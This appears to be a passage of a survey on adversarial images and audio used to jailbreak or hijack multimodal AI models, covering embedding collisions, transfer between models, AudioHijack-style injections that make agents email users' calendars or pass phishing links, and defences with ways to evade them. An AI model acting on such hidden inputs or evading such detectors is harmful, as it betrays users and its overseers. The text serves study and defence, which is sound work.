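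The 100% result in *Unaligning Everything* and the 0.7% result on LLaVA are compatible because they come from different tasks. The first required a classifier to select a matching text, while the second required a language model to interpret an unusual embedding and then give a response that broke its rules.

### Putting a whole instruction into an image

A picture can show a forbidden object, but it can't easily convey an instruction like "explain how to do this". To hide the entire request, an attacker needs an image that can stand in for a typed sentence. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried to make an image's embedding match the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a typed prompt, but this didn't work on LLaVA or PandaGPT.

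They attribute the failure to the modality gap and, in some models, to the small size of the image embedding. ImageBind's pooled embedding of a whole image is only as long as the vector PandaGPT's language model uses for a single token. They also note that replacing a picture's embedding would stop the model from discussing the picture, which would reveal the attack.

They then used full access to the models to adjust the image until the model produced a chosen sentence. In one example, an altered image made LLaVA talk like a pirate while still answering questions about the picture. An image can therefore act as an instruction even if its embedding doesn't match that of a written instruction. They set no limit on how visible the changes could be in those examples.

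Geng and colleagues later made the collision approach work on models that receive hundreds of lists per image, far more than the dozen or so that a typed request may need. They adjusted an image until some of its lists, after the projection layer, were close to those of a harmful request. They needed access to the projection layer and the table that turns tokens into numbers, as well as the encoder.

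GPT-4 sorted the models' responses, and its labels agreed with human ones in about 88% of cases. A model counted as recognising the request if it refused, gave a shallow answer or complied, rather than saying something irrelevant. The table shows the results on the 520 requests when the image came with no text. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Typed request: success | Image: request recognised | Image: success |
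|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 15.6% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 2.7% | 91.7% | 74.2% |
| InternVL, 13 billion | 8.5% | 80.6% | 30.9% |
| InternVL, 34 billion | 4.3% | 86.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.3% | 83.4% | 59.2% |

Models did not always comply with the requests they recognised. The smaller InternVL recognised about four-fifths of the requests but complied with fewer than a third. In both families, the larger model refused typed requests more often but complied more often when the same requests appeared in images. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to larger models being better at recognising requests in images.

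The large LLaVA almost never complied with the typed requests, but it complied with most of the images made to imitate them. If an image had matched its request exactly and the input had contained nothing else, the model would have received the same numbers as for the typed request and presumably refused. The attack works because the match is only approximate. The image conveys enough of the request's meaning for the model to answer, but doesn't trigger the refusal that safety training produces for typed words.

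A test of the large LLaVA's internal states supports this reading. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At its best layer, it correctly classified 87.2% of typed requests but only 72.4% of the images. So an image's closeness to a harmful instruction doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, and here the difference helped the attacker.

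However, these images did not look like harmless photos, because each began as random noise and the researchers didn't try to make it resemble anything else. A reviewer might find no instruction in such an image but would still have reason to ask why someone had submitted it.

### Reading an instruction and refusing it

Newer commercial models often read text in images well, so tests on them can show how a model responds once it has recognized the text. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Cisco researchers Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) turned 1,000 harmful prompts into images of black text on a white background. They tested four models using twelve font sizes, with the providers' separate guardrails switched off. Each model also received typed text telling it to follow the instructions in the image.

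They also used two embedding models to measure the distance between each image's embedding and that of the same words as text. Across the font sizes, attack success rates were higher when the distance was smaller. The correlation r ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 would mean that success rises in a perfect straight line as distance falls.

This correlation mostly reflects legibility. Each r comes from twelve averages, one per font size. Success rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then levelled off. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 1.2% at 6 pixels to 21.6% at 10, but was 18.0% at 28, even though the distance kept falling. The closest prompts also did not always do best. Images of prompts written with the GPTFuzz method were the closest to their text on average, but they never succeeded on GPT-4o. Images of prompts written with another method, TAP, were further from their text and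 succeeded 38.4% of the time.

None of these images came close to colliding with its text. In one embedding model, the average distances correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.20 for the smallest font and 0.41 for the largest, because the squared distance between embeddings of length 1 equals 2(1 − cosine similarity).

Distance also can't explain the differences between models. The same 20-pixel images, with the same distances, succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 73.8% on Mistral-Large-3. When the researchers typed the prompts instead, the rates were 35.6% and 85.0%. GPT-4o was much less likely to comply with a request in an image than with a typed one. The older open models that Geng and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern.

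In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested whether bringing an image's embedding closer to that of the text it shows causes more attacks to succeed. They altered the pixels of images of text that were tiny, blurred, rotated or otherwise degraded. For each type of degradation, they used 50 prompts that worked on GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images.

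Altering the images of 6-pixel text made more of the requests readable to GPT-4o, but the model mostly refused them. Before the alteration, it couldn't read 35 of the images and refused 10. Afterwards, it couldn't read 10 and refused 28, and only one attack succeeded. Mistral-Large-3 also refused more often after the alteration in one setting, where the attack success rate fell from 86% to 74%.

Claude was less resistant. On heavily blurred text, its empty responses fell from 39 to 14, and attacks succeeded on 28% of the images. On rotated text, refusals fell from 27 to 19 and the success rate rose to 22%. Cisco interprets the fall in refusals as evidence that the altered images confuse the model's safety reasoning. But the researchers had selected cases that started at 0% for Claude, so random variation could only appear as an increase. The gain in readability is convincing, but the claim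 that the alteration weakens refusals needs a comparison with random pixel changes of the same size, which they don't report.

The strongest evidence is that a disguised picture could make open models from 2023 talk about something a person wouldn't see in it, and often produce forbidden content about it. Geng and colleagues showed that a collision can also convey a whole instruction that a model obeys, but their images began as noise. The Cisco tests used visible or degraded text, so they don't show that a harmless photo can do the same to a model that refuses most harmful requests. That remains an assumption, and it also depends on whether an image made with one encoder works on a model that uses another.

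## Does an image made against one model work on another?

An embedding collision holds only for the encoder the attacker built it on. Another encoder may give the same two files very different embeddings, as DINOv2 did with the dog photos that CLIP embedded nearly identically.

Most attackers can't see inside commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so they have to build an image on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the commercial one. The threat is mostly confined to systems made from public parts if transfer is rare, but extends to almost any system that accepts images if it is common. Experiments have found both rare and common transfer, depending largely on what the attacker wants the second model to do.

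### Jailbreak images that worked on one model only

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that combine different encoders and language models. With full access to a model, they adjusted an image to make harmful answers to a set of requests as likely as possible. They didn't try to match another picture's embedding, so these images were not collisions.

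Each image jailbroke the model it was built on, but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Images built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

Images transferred only between near-copies. In one test, four models started from identical parameters and had overlapping training data. An image built on one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three, as judged by Claude 3 Opus, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model it was built on scored about 87.5%. Images built on eight such near-copies transferred almost fully to a ninth, but not at all if its developers had first trained its projection layer separately.

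Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks transfer poorly because an attacker has so many images to choose from. An attack that adds 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can produce about 10^104 texts. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^1,894,000 images. With so many options, it may be easy to find an image that exploits the quirks of eight particular models without relying on anything that other models share. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. The researchers report that a serious effort to find transferable images mostly failed, but they don't claim that transfer is impossible.

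Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) had the same difficulty with a different model design in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. Meta's Chameleon models turn an image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and process them together with the text. This conversion involves rounding, so the researchers trained a smooth substitute for it to calculate how each pixel affects the answer.

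With the substitute in place, the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon gave harmful answers to about 70% of 80 test requests, compared with 2.5% without an attack. With the normal conversion restored, one type of image still succeeded on 47.5% of requests, and the other on none. Neither type produced any harmful answers from the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On LLaVA-1.6, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.8% to 10.0%, a difference of one request out of 80. Strings of text built on the small Chameleon transferred much better, and the best raised LLaVA-1.6's rate to 41.3%.

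### Two networks with the same answers and different numbers

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain why text jailbreaks transfer between models while jailbreak images do not. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representation, the internal numbers it calculates from the input.

Their explanation starts with two simple networks. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) of H numbers and calculates its output as f(x) = w·φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second has the same representation, but rotated, and its weights compensate for the rotation. If Q is the matrix of the rotation, the second network's representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw. The rotations cancel:

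(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same output for every input, so an attack on the input of one has the same effect on the other.

Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the representation instead. This shifts the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For a given length of δ, the attacker affects the first network most by pointing δ in the direction of w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

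R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw, and the ratio R is cos θ because a rotation doesn't change lengths. The attack transfers fully when R is 1, has no effect on the second network when R is 0, and pushes that network's output the wrong way when R is negative. For example, a quarter turn in two dimensions takes w = (1, 0) to (0, 1), so R is 0.

If the rotation is random, Qw is equally likely to point in any direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random list of H numbers with length 1. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/H on average. The average size of R itself is approximately

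E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

For H = 1,024, this is √(2/3,217), or about 0.025. On average, then, the attack has a fortieth of its original effect on the second network, and half the time it pushes in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues also give a bound on larger effects:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 1,024 dimensions, the chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is at most 1.2%, and the chance of keeping a fifth is at most about 3 in a billion. As the number of dimensions grows, the average effect falls more slowly than these chances do, halving each time the number quadruples.

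### Does the explanation apply to images?

An obvious objection to using this result for jailbreak images is that they change the input, and in the two-network model input changes transfer perfectly. Such changes also transfer in practice between ordinary image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this on ten classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, where changes to the pixels transferred but changes to the internal layers mostly did not.

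They reply that text is the real input of a vision-language model, while an image acts more like a disturbance to the language model's internal numbers. Each model's projection layer translates images in its own way. When they compared models on 100 test images, no two models represented the images similarly immediately after that layer. When they bypassed the encoder and projection layer and directly attacked the numbers entering the language model, the attacks transferred. Their explanation also fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that training the projection layer separately prevented transfer.

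The evidence makes the projection layer a plausible obstacle to transfer. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, so 0.025 isn't a prediction for real models. They also measured similarity only in models with a separate encoder and projection layer, so the extension to Chameleon is a conjecture.

The theory predicts that attacks on representations will transfer when two models represent things in nearly the same way, since θ is then small and R is close to 1. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a Llama language model further on three datasets and saved 12 versions along the way. They attacked these versions and the original by inserting lists of numbers, which need not correspond to real words, before the prompt. The attacks transferred consistently among these models, many at full strength, but almost never transferred between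 independently developed language models.

The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 for every pair of the 13 related models, compared with below 0.05 for independent models. CKA, another common measure of similarity, was less informative because it exceeded 0.99 for the related models but also came close to that for some independent ones. Only some kinds of similarity seem to predict transfer. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, which could make these attacks transfer more easily in future.

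### Making a commercial model describe another picture

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, a method that alters a photo so that a commercial model describes an unrelated target picture instead. This is a more modest goal than a jailbreak. The researchers built the images on four open CLIP encoders, without access to any commercial model's internals.

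The method changes the photo's pixels to bring its embedding closer to the target's, on average, across all four encoders and many partial views of the photo. This favors changes that help with most encoders and views over those that help with only one. These changes probably also bring the photo's embedding closer to the target's in other encoders.

The main test used 100 pairs of photos and targets and a perturbation budget of 16/255. At that budget, participants in the researchers' own study missed more than half of the altered images. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored how well each response matched the target's content, and a score above 0.3 counted as success. A stricter measure required the response to match every keyword that people had assigned to the target. The table gives results under both measures, then results under the first measure for a larger sample and for smaller budgets.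 These further tests did not include Claude.

| Model | Success, 16/255 | All keywords, 16/255 | Success on 1,000 pairs, 16/255 | Success, 8/255 | Success, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% | 53% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 18% | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 47% | 97% | 98% | 57% |
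| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 35% | 88% | 69% | 20% |

These results are clear evidence of transfer. The judge seldom found a match by chance, since an older method that uses one CLIP encoder at a time never scored above 5% on these models. But the 0.3 threshold is lenient, and far fewer responses contained all the keywords. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because GPT-6 Luna's rate at 16/255 was 76% in the main comparison but 58% in another test, and GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the attacked models.

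The GPT-6 models seem harder to fool than their predecessors. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack and reports in its full title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The newer M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-5 96% to 100% of the time. The original M-Attack reached only 40% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Part of the difference could come from the choice of judge, however, because GPT-4o scored the earlier models' responses.

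More reasoning gave little protection. GPT-5 was just as vulnerable at its highest reasoning setting as at its medium one. OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images, described the target 98% of the time. It sometimes detected suspicious marks in the image, but its final answer still described the target. Reasoning can help only if the encoder's output still contains some sign of the original photo or of the alteration.

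The success rate also depends on the choice of surrogate. In earlier tests, Zhao and colleagues built images on four pairs of encoders. Success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on GPT-4o and from 5% to 70% on Claude 3.7. An attacker who can't see a model's encoder may therefore need to try several surrogates.

Zhao and colleagues altered images to match a target in one encoder, then measured their similarity to the target in another. The images transferred better within an encoder family, which fits the idea that transfer depends on similar representations. In one CLIP encoder, images built on other CLIP encoders reached an average similarity of 0.45 to 0.57, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for images built on DINOv2 encoders. In a DINOv2 encoder, images built on its own family reached 0.32 to 0.45, compared with 0.11 to 0.24 for images built on CLIP encoders. Images that closely match the target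 in one encoder match it less closely in another, but often still closely enough to change a description.

### How small the change can be

The low success rates at 4/255 could mean that vision-language models resist such small changes, or that the attacks are too weak. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tested this with full access to Qwen3-VL. The attack matched every vector that reaches the language model to the vector at the same position in the target picture. These included the features that Qwen3-VL sends directly from intermediate layers of its encoder, so those extra features did not prevent the attack.

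The standard for success was stricter than the one for M-Attack-V2. The model had to identify the target as the main object, answer that the target was present and answer that the original object was absent. On 469 pairs of images, the attack met all three conditions 8.7% of the time at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. On video, its success rate was 35.9% at 1/255, where no pixel value changes by more than one brightness level.

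At 4/255, the model confirmed the target's presence in 80.6% of the images, more than twice the rate of complete replacement. In many of the other cases, it described a mixture of the two pictures. Even some complete replacements kept part of the original scene. In one, a cat from the target picture appeared on the stone steps from the source photo. A measure that only looks for the target's content can count such mixtures as successes, which is another reason for caution about the M-Attack-V2 percentages.

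The results show that very small changes to an image can be enough, but they don't show that the changes work on a model the attacker can't inspect. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar didn't test transfer or require the images to survive compression and resizing. They describe their budgets as the change needed to replace the content alone, without the extra change a practical attack might need.

### Why descriptions transfer better than jailbreaks

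An image that changes what a model recognizes should transfer to other models more easily than one that makes a model break its rules. Any good vision model has to distinguish cats from dogs, however it represents them internally. If an altered photo contains enough of what several encoders treat as evidence of a cat, another encoder is likely to treat it as a cat too. The attack then works if the model simply describes the image as it normally would.

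The jailbreak images built by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues had to produce whatever internal numbers would stop a particular model from refusing, without relying on a meaning shared between models. Those numbers depend on the model's projection layer, language model and safety training, so there is no reason to expect another model to respond to them in the same way.

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found a similar contrast within a single model. They compared images adjusted to match a target's embedding with images adjusted to make Qwen3-VL give a chosen answer to one question. The chosen-answer images did well on that question, but when asked for a free description, the model often reported the original object instead of the target. The embedding-matched images did better on every other question. An image built to force certain words can fail when only the question changes,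 so it isn't surprising that it fails on a different model.

This explanation is likely but not proven, because the experiments differ in their methods as well as their goals. Schaeffer and colleagues used simpler methods from 2024, while M-Attack-V2 includes several techniques designed to improve transfer. A direct comparison would apply equally strong methods to both goals on the same models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single, visibly patterned image raised the average jailbreak rate on three commercial models from 20% to 32%. Better methods can therefore make jailbreaks transfer to some extent, though much less than descriptions do.

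Poor transfer is also a feature of optimised images, not of image jailbreaks in general. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got past the safety training of six leading models with puzzles, symbols and substituted objects. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a request written in visual symbols succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. These images rely on the model working out their meaning, so they don't depend on the numbers in a particular encoder. A human reviewer could in principle work out the meaning too.

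An attacker might make a harmless photo look like a forbidden item to a commercial model and then ask about "the item in the picture", as in the split requests of Shayegani and colleagues. M-Attack-V2 makes the first step more realistic, but its tests didn't include the second.

### One encoder in many systems

When two systems use the same encoder, a collision built for one is also a collision in the other. An attacker could, for example, build an image using the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and use it against the 72-billion-parameter version. Zini and colleagues argue that the same applies to any system with a publicly available encoder, although they didn't test transfer between systems.

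A shared encoder should help an attacker who wants a false description much more than one who wants a jailbreak. An image made to collide with a photo of an ambulance has nearly the same embedding as that photo, and every model trained on that encoder should have learned to interpret such embeddings. An image that forces harmful answers from one model may have an embedding unlike that of any ordinary picture, and another language model may not interpret it the same way. This could explain why a shared encoder did not help jailbreak images transfer in the Prismatic results.

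An attacker can prepare an image once, check it on a small open model that shares the target's encoder without alerting anyone, and use it against every other product with that encoder. A developer could break an exact match by changing the encoder's parameters, but the M-Attack-V2 results suggest that an image built on several related encoders might still work.

Access to the right encoder doesn't guarantee success. Zini and colleagues had each model's own encoder and tried to make the model describe a randomly chosen target picture. With a budget of about 13/255, they succeeded with 41% of 1,000 image pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. When any wrong description counted as a success, they succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models.

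## Does the same thing happen with sound?

An attacker can alter a recording in much the same way as an image. Speech recordings often store 16,000 numbers per second, so a 15-second clip has 240,000 values to adjust, more than a 224-by-224-pixel image. The most thoroughly tested attack on audio models adjusts a recording until the model gives the response the attacker wants, rather than matching embeddings. This produces behavioural equivalence, which doesn't require an embedding collision.

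### How an audio model takes in sound

An audio-language model is a language model that also accepts sound as input. Earlier voice systems used one program to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to answer the transcript, and another program to speak the answer, so the language model received only words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) examined how much information beyond the words reaches the model, using cases where something in the voice should affect the response. A system that transcribed first responded almost identically to a recording and to its transcript. Eleven models that take in sound directly showed larger differences between the two responses.

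Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, describe three designs for taking in sound directly. In models that use continuous features, an encoder turns the recording into a series of lists of numbers, and an adapter converts them for the language model, much as LLaVA's projection layer does for images. Models that use discrete tokens add a rounding step, which replaces each list with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If eₜ is the encoder's output at moment t and cₖ is entry k of the codebook, the token is

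zₜ = the k that minimises ‖eₜ − cₖ‖

The language model then treats the token like a word in its vocabulary. Hybrid models, such as Kimi-Audio, use both continuous features and tokens.

Rounding creates exact collisions. Suppose the codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1. Encoder outputs of 0.1 and 0.4 both become 0, so the language model can't distinguish them. Many small changes to the encoder output also leave the token the same, but a change from 0.49 to 0.51 switches it.

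Developers have to weigh this against what rounding loses. *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025) notes that tokens are more compact but less precise, while continuous features keep fine detail about sound and timing. That detail helps a model recognise a tone of voice, but according to *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), it also gives audio more ways to affect how the model interprets the input.

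### An attacker who controls only the recording

In 2023, Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used their prompt injection method on sounds. An altered sound made the model include an instruction in its reply. The reply stayed in the conversation, so the instruction could influence the model's later replies. They tested this on a few examples as a proof of concept, again with no limit on the size of the changes.

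Chen and colleagues developed the idea into a method called AudioHijack and tested it systematically. Their attacker is a third party who alters a recording that a user later gives to a model, perhaps to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The recording could come from an online video, another participant in a call, or a message that an agent retrieves. The attacker can't see or change what the user types or says to the model, but needs full access to the model or a closely related one, which is realistic when a developer publishes an open version.

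The researchers considered mixing a spoken command into the recording, but a user could hear it, and it would work only on models that follow spoken instructions. They also considered matching the recording's embedding to that of a written instruction, but rejected this because the modality gap between audio and text often makes such matches unstable or ineffective.

They cite earlier work for this claim and don't report a test of their own. Attempts to match images to texts have had mixed results. The argument also applies only to text targets, since an attacker who matched one recording to another would not have to cross the gap.

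AudioHijack works on the model's output instead. Let r be the response the attacker wants and c a user's request. The method looks for an altered recording x̂ that stays close to the original and minimises

average over c of −log p(r | x̂, c)

The response r might be "I can't help with that", or an agreement to email the user's calendar to the attacker. Each word a language model generates depends on the words before it, so once the model has written that it will send the calendar, it often does.

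This formula doesn't refer to the embedding of any instruction. The altered recording and a genuine request to email the calendar lead to the same action, but their embeddings may be far apart. A check that compares a recording's embedding with those of known malicious instructions would therefore probably miss the attack.

Because the attacker doesn't know the user's request, the researchers built each recording using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others. They also trained the recordings to attract more of the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each part of the input when choosing the next word. On the model Voxtral-Mini, recordings built for a single request, without this attention training, caused the intended behaviour with new requests 18% to 65% of the time. Recordings built for many requests did so more than 77% of the time.

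### Results on open models and commercial agents

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models. They tried to make each one claim that it heard nothing, refuse the user's request, give false information, pass on a phishing link or adopt a persona. On the three models that could use tools, they also tried to trigger unauthorised actions. Average success rates on unseen requests ranged from 79% to 96%. Three language models judged most of the responses, but for tool use the researchers checked whether the action ran with the attacker's details.

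SpeechGPT was much more resistant, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the two other models that use only tokens. This makes sense, because with fewer tokens, a recording usually has to change more before it maps to a different one. But the evidence comes from one model, which may differ from the others in other ways.

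The attack worked well on the two models with larger token vocabularies, so rounding alone doesn't protect a model. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built an attack using access to one system's encoder. It changed 99.9% of the tokens that the system produced from speech, compared with 56% for random noise of the same energy.

In the hardest tool test, the recording had to make a model list the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on Ultravox, 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Voxtral-Mini. The rate was lowest on Voxtral-Mini because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

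The researchers then tested recordings developed on open models against three commercial voice agents. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 recordings that had already worked on the open model, so the table shows how often working recordings transferred, not the attack's overall success rate.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral's Voxtral Mini | Mistral's Voxtral Small |
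|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses tools | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, the researchers made the recordings using open versions of the same models. Voxtral Small was a harder test because its language model is much larger than Voxtral Mini's, though the two share an audio encoder. Many recordings still transferred, whereas the jailbreak images in the Prismatic tests mostly failed even on models with the same encoder. Similar training by the same developer could explain the difference, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. They also say that transfer between model families remains weak, so the results don't show that the attack would work on GPT or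 Gemini.

An attacker can succeed by altering only part of a recording. Altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the small model Gemma-3n respond that it heard nothing 97% of the time. For a ten-minute recording, the rate was 58% with 15 seconds altered and 89% with 30 seconds altered. Someone who checks a long recording by listening to a few short samples could easily miss the altered part.

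### Defences against AudioHijack

Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried did little. Adding a warning and examples of prompt injection to the model's prompt lowered success rates by less than 7 percentage points, except for attacks that produced refusals or phishing links. Asking the model whether its response reflected the user's request caught only 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of harmless cases. It missed almost all the attacks that made the model refuse or say it heard nothing, because such responses can look normal.

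They also tested a detector that hides parts of the recording from the model and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that compares the model's output before and after distorting the recording, for example by filtering it, scored below 0.6.

A detector based on attention worked much better. It compares how much attention the model's response gives to the recording with how much it gives to the user's request. Of the recordings it flagged, 98% were malicious (precision), and it caught 93% of all the malicious recordings (recall).

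An attacker who knew about the detector could make the recording attract less attention. This lowered the detector's precision to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the malicious recordings. The attack's success rate dropped by no more than 10 percentage points.

Even the original precision could overstate the detector's performance in practice, because malicious recordings are probably rare. If half the recordings in the test were malicious, the detector raised false alarms on about 2% of the harmless ones. On a service where one recording in 1,000 is malicious, the same rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. The detector also needs access to the model's internal attention, so a customer who uses a commercial model through its public interface can't run it.

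### What listeners notice

Chen and colleagues describe their altered recordings as imperceptible, but they measured signal quality and didn't run a listening test. Their method makes the changes resemble the natural echo of a room. In speech, the signal had about 800 times the power of the changes, compared with about 160 times for the better of two standard methods. However, they measured the changes against a version of the original that already had an echo, so the figure doesn't show how different the altered recording would sound from the original. This evidence doesn't support the word "inaudible" in the headline of CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*.

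Listening tests on other attacks show that people can understand a recording correctly without knowing what it makes a model do. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) altered recordings of harmless phrases such as "How's the weather today?" to make five open models give harmful answers. By one standard measure, the attack succeeded on 46% of 100 harmful requests from one benchmark and 71% of 23 from another. Five listeners, who hadn't been told what to expect, each heard 66 altered clips and identified the words correctly every time.

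The clips used only two phrases, and hearing them repeatedly may have helped listeners understand them. The recordings may also have had noticeable distortion, so a listener could understand every word and still suspect that something was wrong. The attack is less useful for obtaining harmful information than the success rates suggest. The researchers first got a harmful answer from the model and then adjusted the recording until the model repeated something close to it, so an attacker would already have the answer.

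Added speech misleads a model more often as it becomes easier to hear. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), 16 people watched videos with a misleading voice added at different volumes. Listeners missed the quietest version in 77% of ratings and never understood all its words. That version raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only from 18.3% with the voice muted to 21.9%. At the loudest volume reported, the rate reached 54.7%, but everyone noticed the voice. However, the researchers used ordinary speech and didn't adjust it to exploit the model's encoder.

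In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that play a command while the user is speaking. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory used a Doubao AI phone without knowing when an attack would come. With ultrasound commands, the phone carried out the attacker's action about 60% of the time, and the volunteers seldom noticed the commands. When the command was in an unfamiliar dialect, people might hear a voice but not understand it. These attacks exploit the phone's microphone or the listener's limited knowledge of languages. They contain a real spoken command, so they don't need an embedding collision.

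### Is a transcript a reliable check?

A transcript is most useful as a check when the language model works from the same transcript. An altered recording can then affect the model only through the transcribed words, which a content filter can also read. The transcriber can still make mistakes. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* recounts Carlini and Wagner's 2018 demonstration that altered speech could make a transcriber write a malicious command, but that command would at least appear in the transcript, where the filter could read it.

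If the model takes in sound directly, the transcript is a separate interpretation of the recording. A transcriber might write down the altered weather question exactly as people hear it, and the transcript would then contain nothing for a filter to block. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test any transcribers.

A transcriber and an audio-language model can also both fail on the same kind of altered recording. Zhang and colleagues altered speech to move its embeddings away from those of the original, without a particular target. They used open encoders to create the changes and tested them on other systems. On one set of English recordings, the changes raised the word error rate of GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1%, while random noise raised it to 6.7%. Qwen2-Audio's error rate on the same set rose from 3% to 97%.

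These changes made the transcripts wrong but didn't produce text the attacker had chosen. A reviewer might notice a badly garbled transcript, but smaller errors are harder to spot because a few wrong words can change a sentence's meaning while it still reads normally.

Text filters can be trained to tolerate some transcription errors. *AudioGuard* (2026) combines a filter for transcripts with another for the sound itself. Training the text filter on transcripts with realistic errors raised its accuracy on one speech test from 90.2% to 93.6%. But for risks in the sound itself, most of the improvement came from the sound filter.

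Liu and colleagues use transcription differently, to find a second speaker. Their defence separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and transcribes the quieter one. It blocks the input if the quieter voice is a different person saying something meaningful. This reduced the average success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%. The false alarm rate was low with street or bus noise but reached 35% in recordings of a small meeting with several people talking. The defence would also probably miss AudioHijack, which doesn't add a second voice.

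## What happens when an agent acts on such images or files?

A chatbot that misreads an image gives a wrong answer, and someone may notice the mistake before acting on it. An agent can act on its own mistake by running a command or sending a file. For example, an altered recording made some audio models email a user's calendar to an attacker.

### How a computer-use agent works

A computer-use agent carries out tasks by looking at a computer's screen and using its mouse and keyboard. Suppose a user asks one to summarise the latest posts on a social media site. The agent repeats five steps until it has finished:

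1. It takes a screenshot.
2. Software prepares the screenshot for the model. In the agents that Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked in *MIP against Agent*, a screen parser drew numbered boxes around buttons, text and pictures and wrote a description of each. Another step resized the picture.
3. A vision-language model receives the picture, the descriptions, the user's request and a record of earlier steps, and writes what to do next.
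4. An action parser searches the model's text for a command in a fixed format, such as a mouse click at a certain position.
5. The computer executes the command, which usually changes what is on the screen.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, describe the last three steps with three equations:

yₜ = M(Iₜ, b, hₜ)

aₜ = P(yₜ)

Eₜ₊₁ = T(Eₜ, aₜ)

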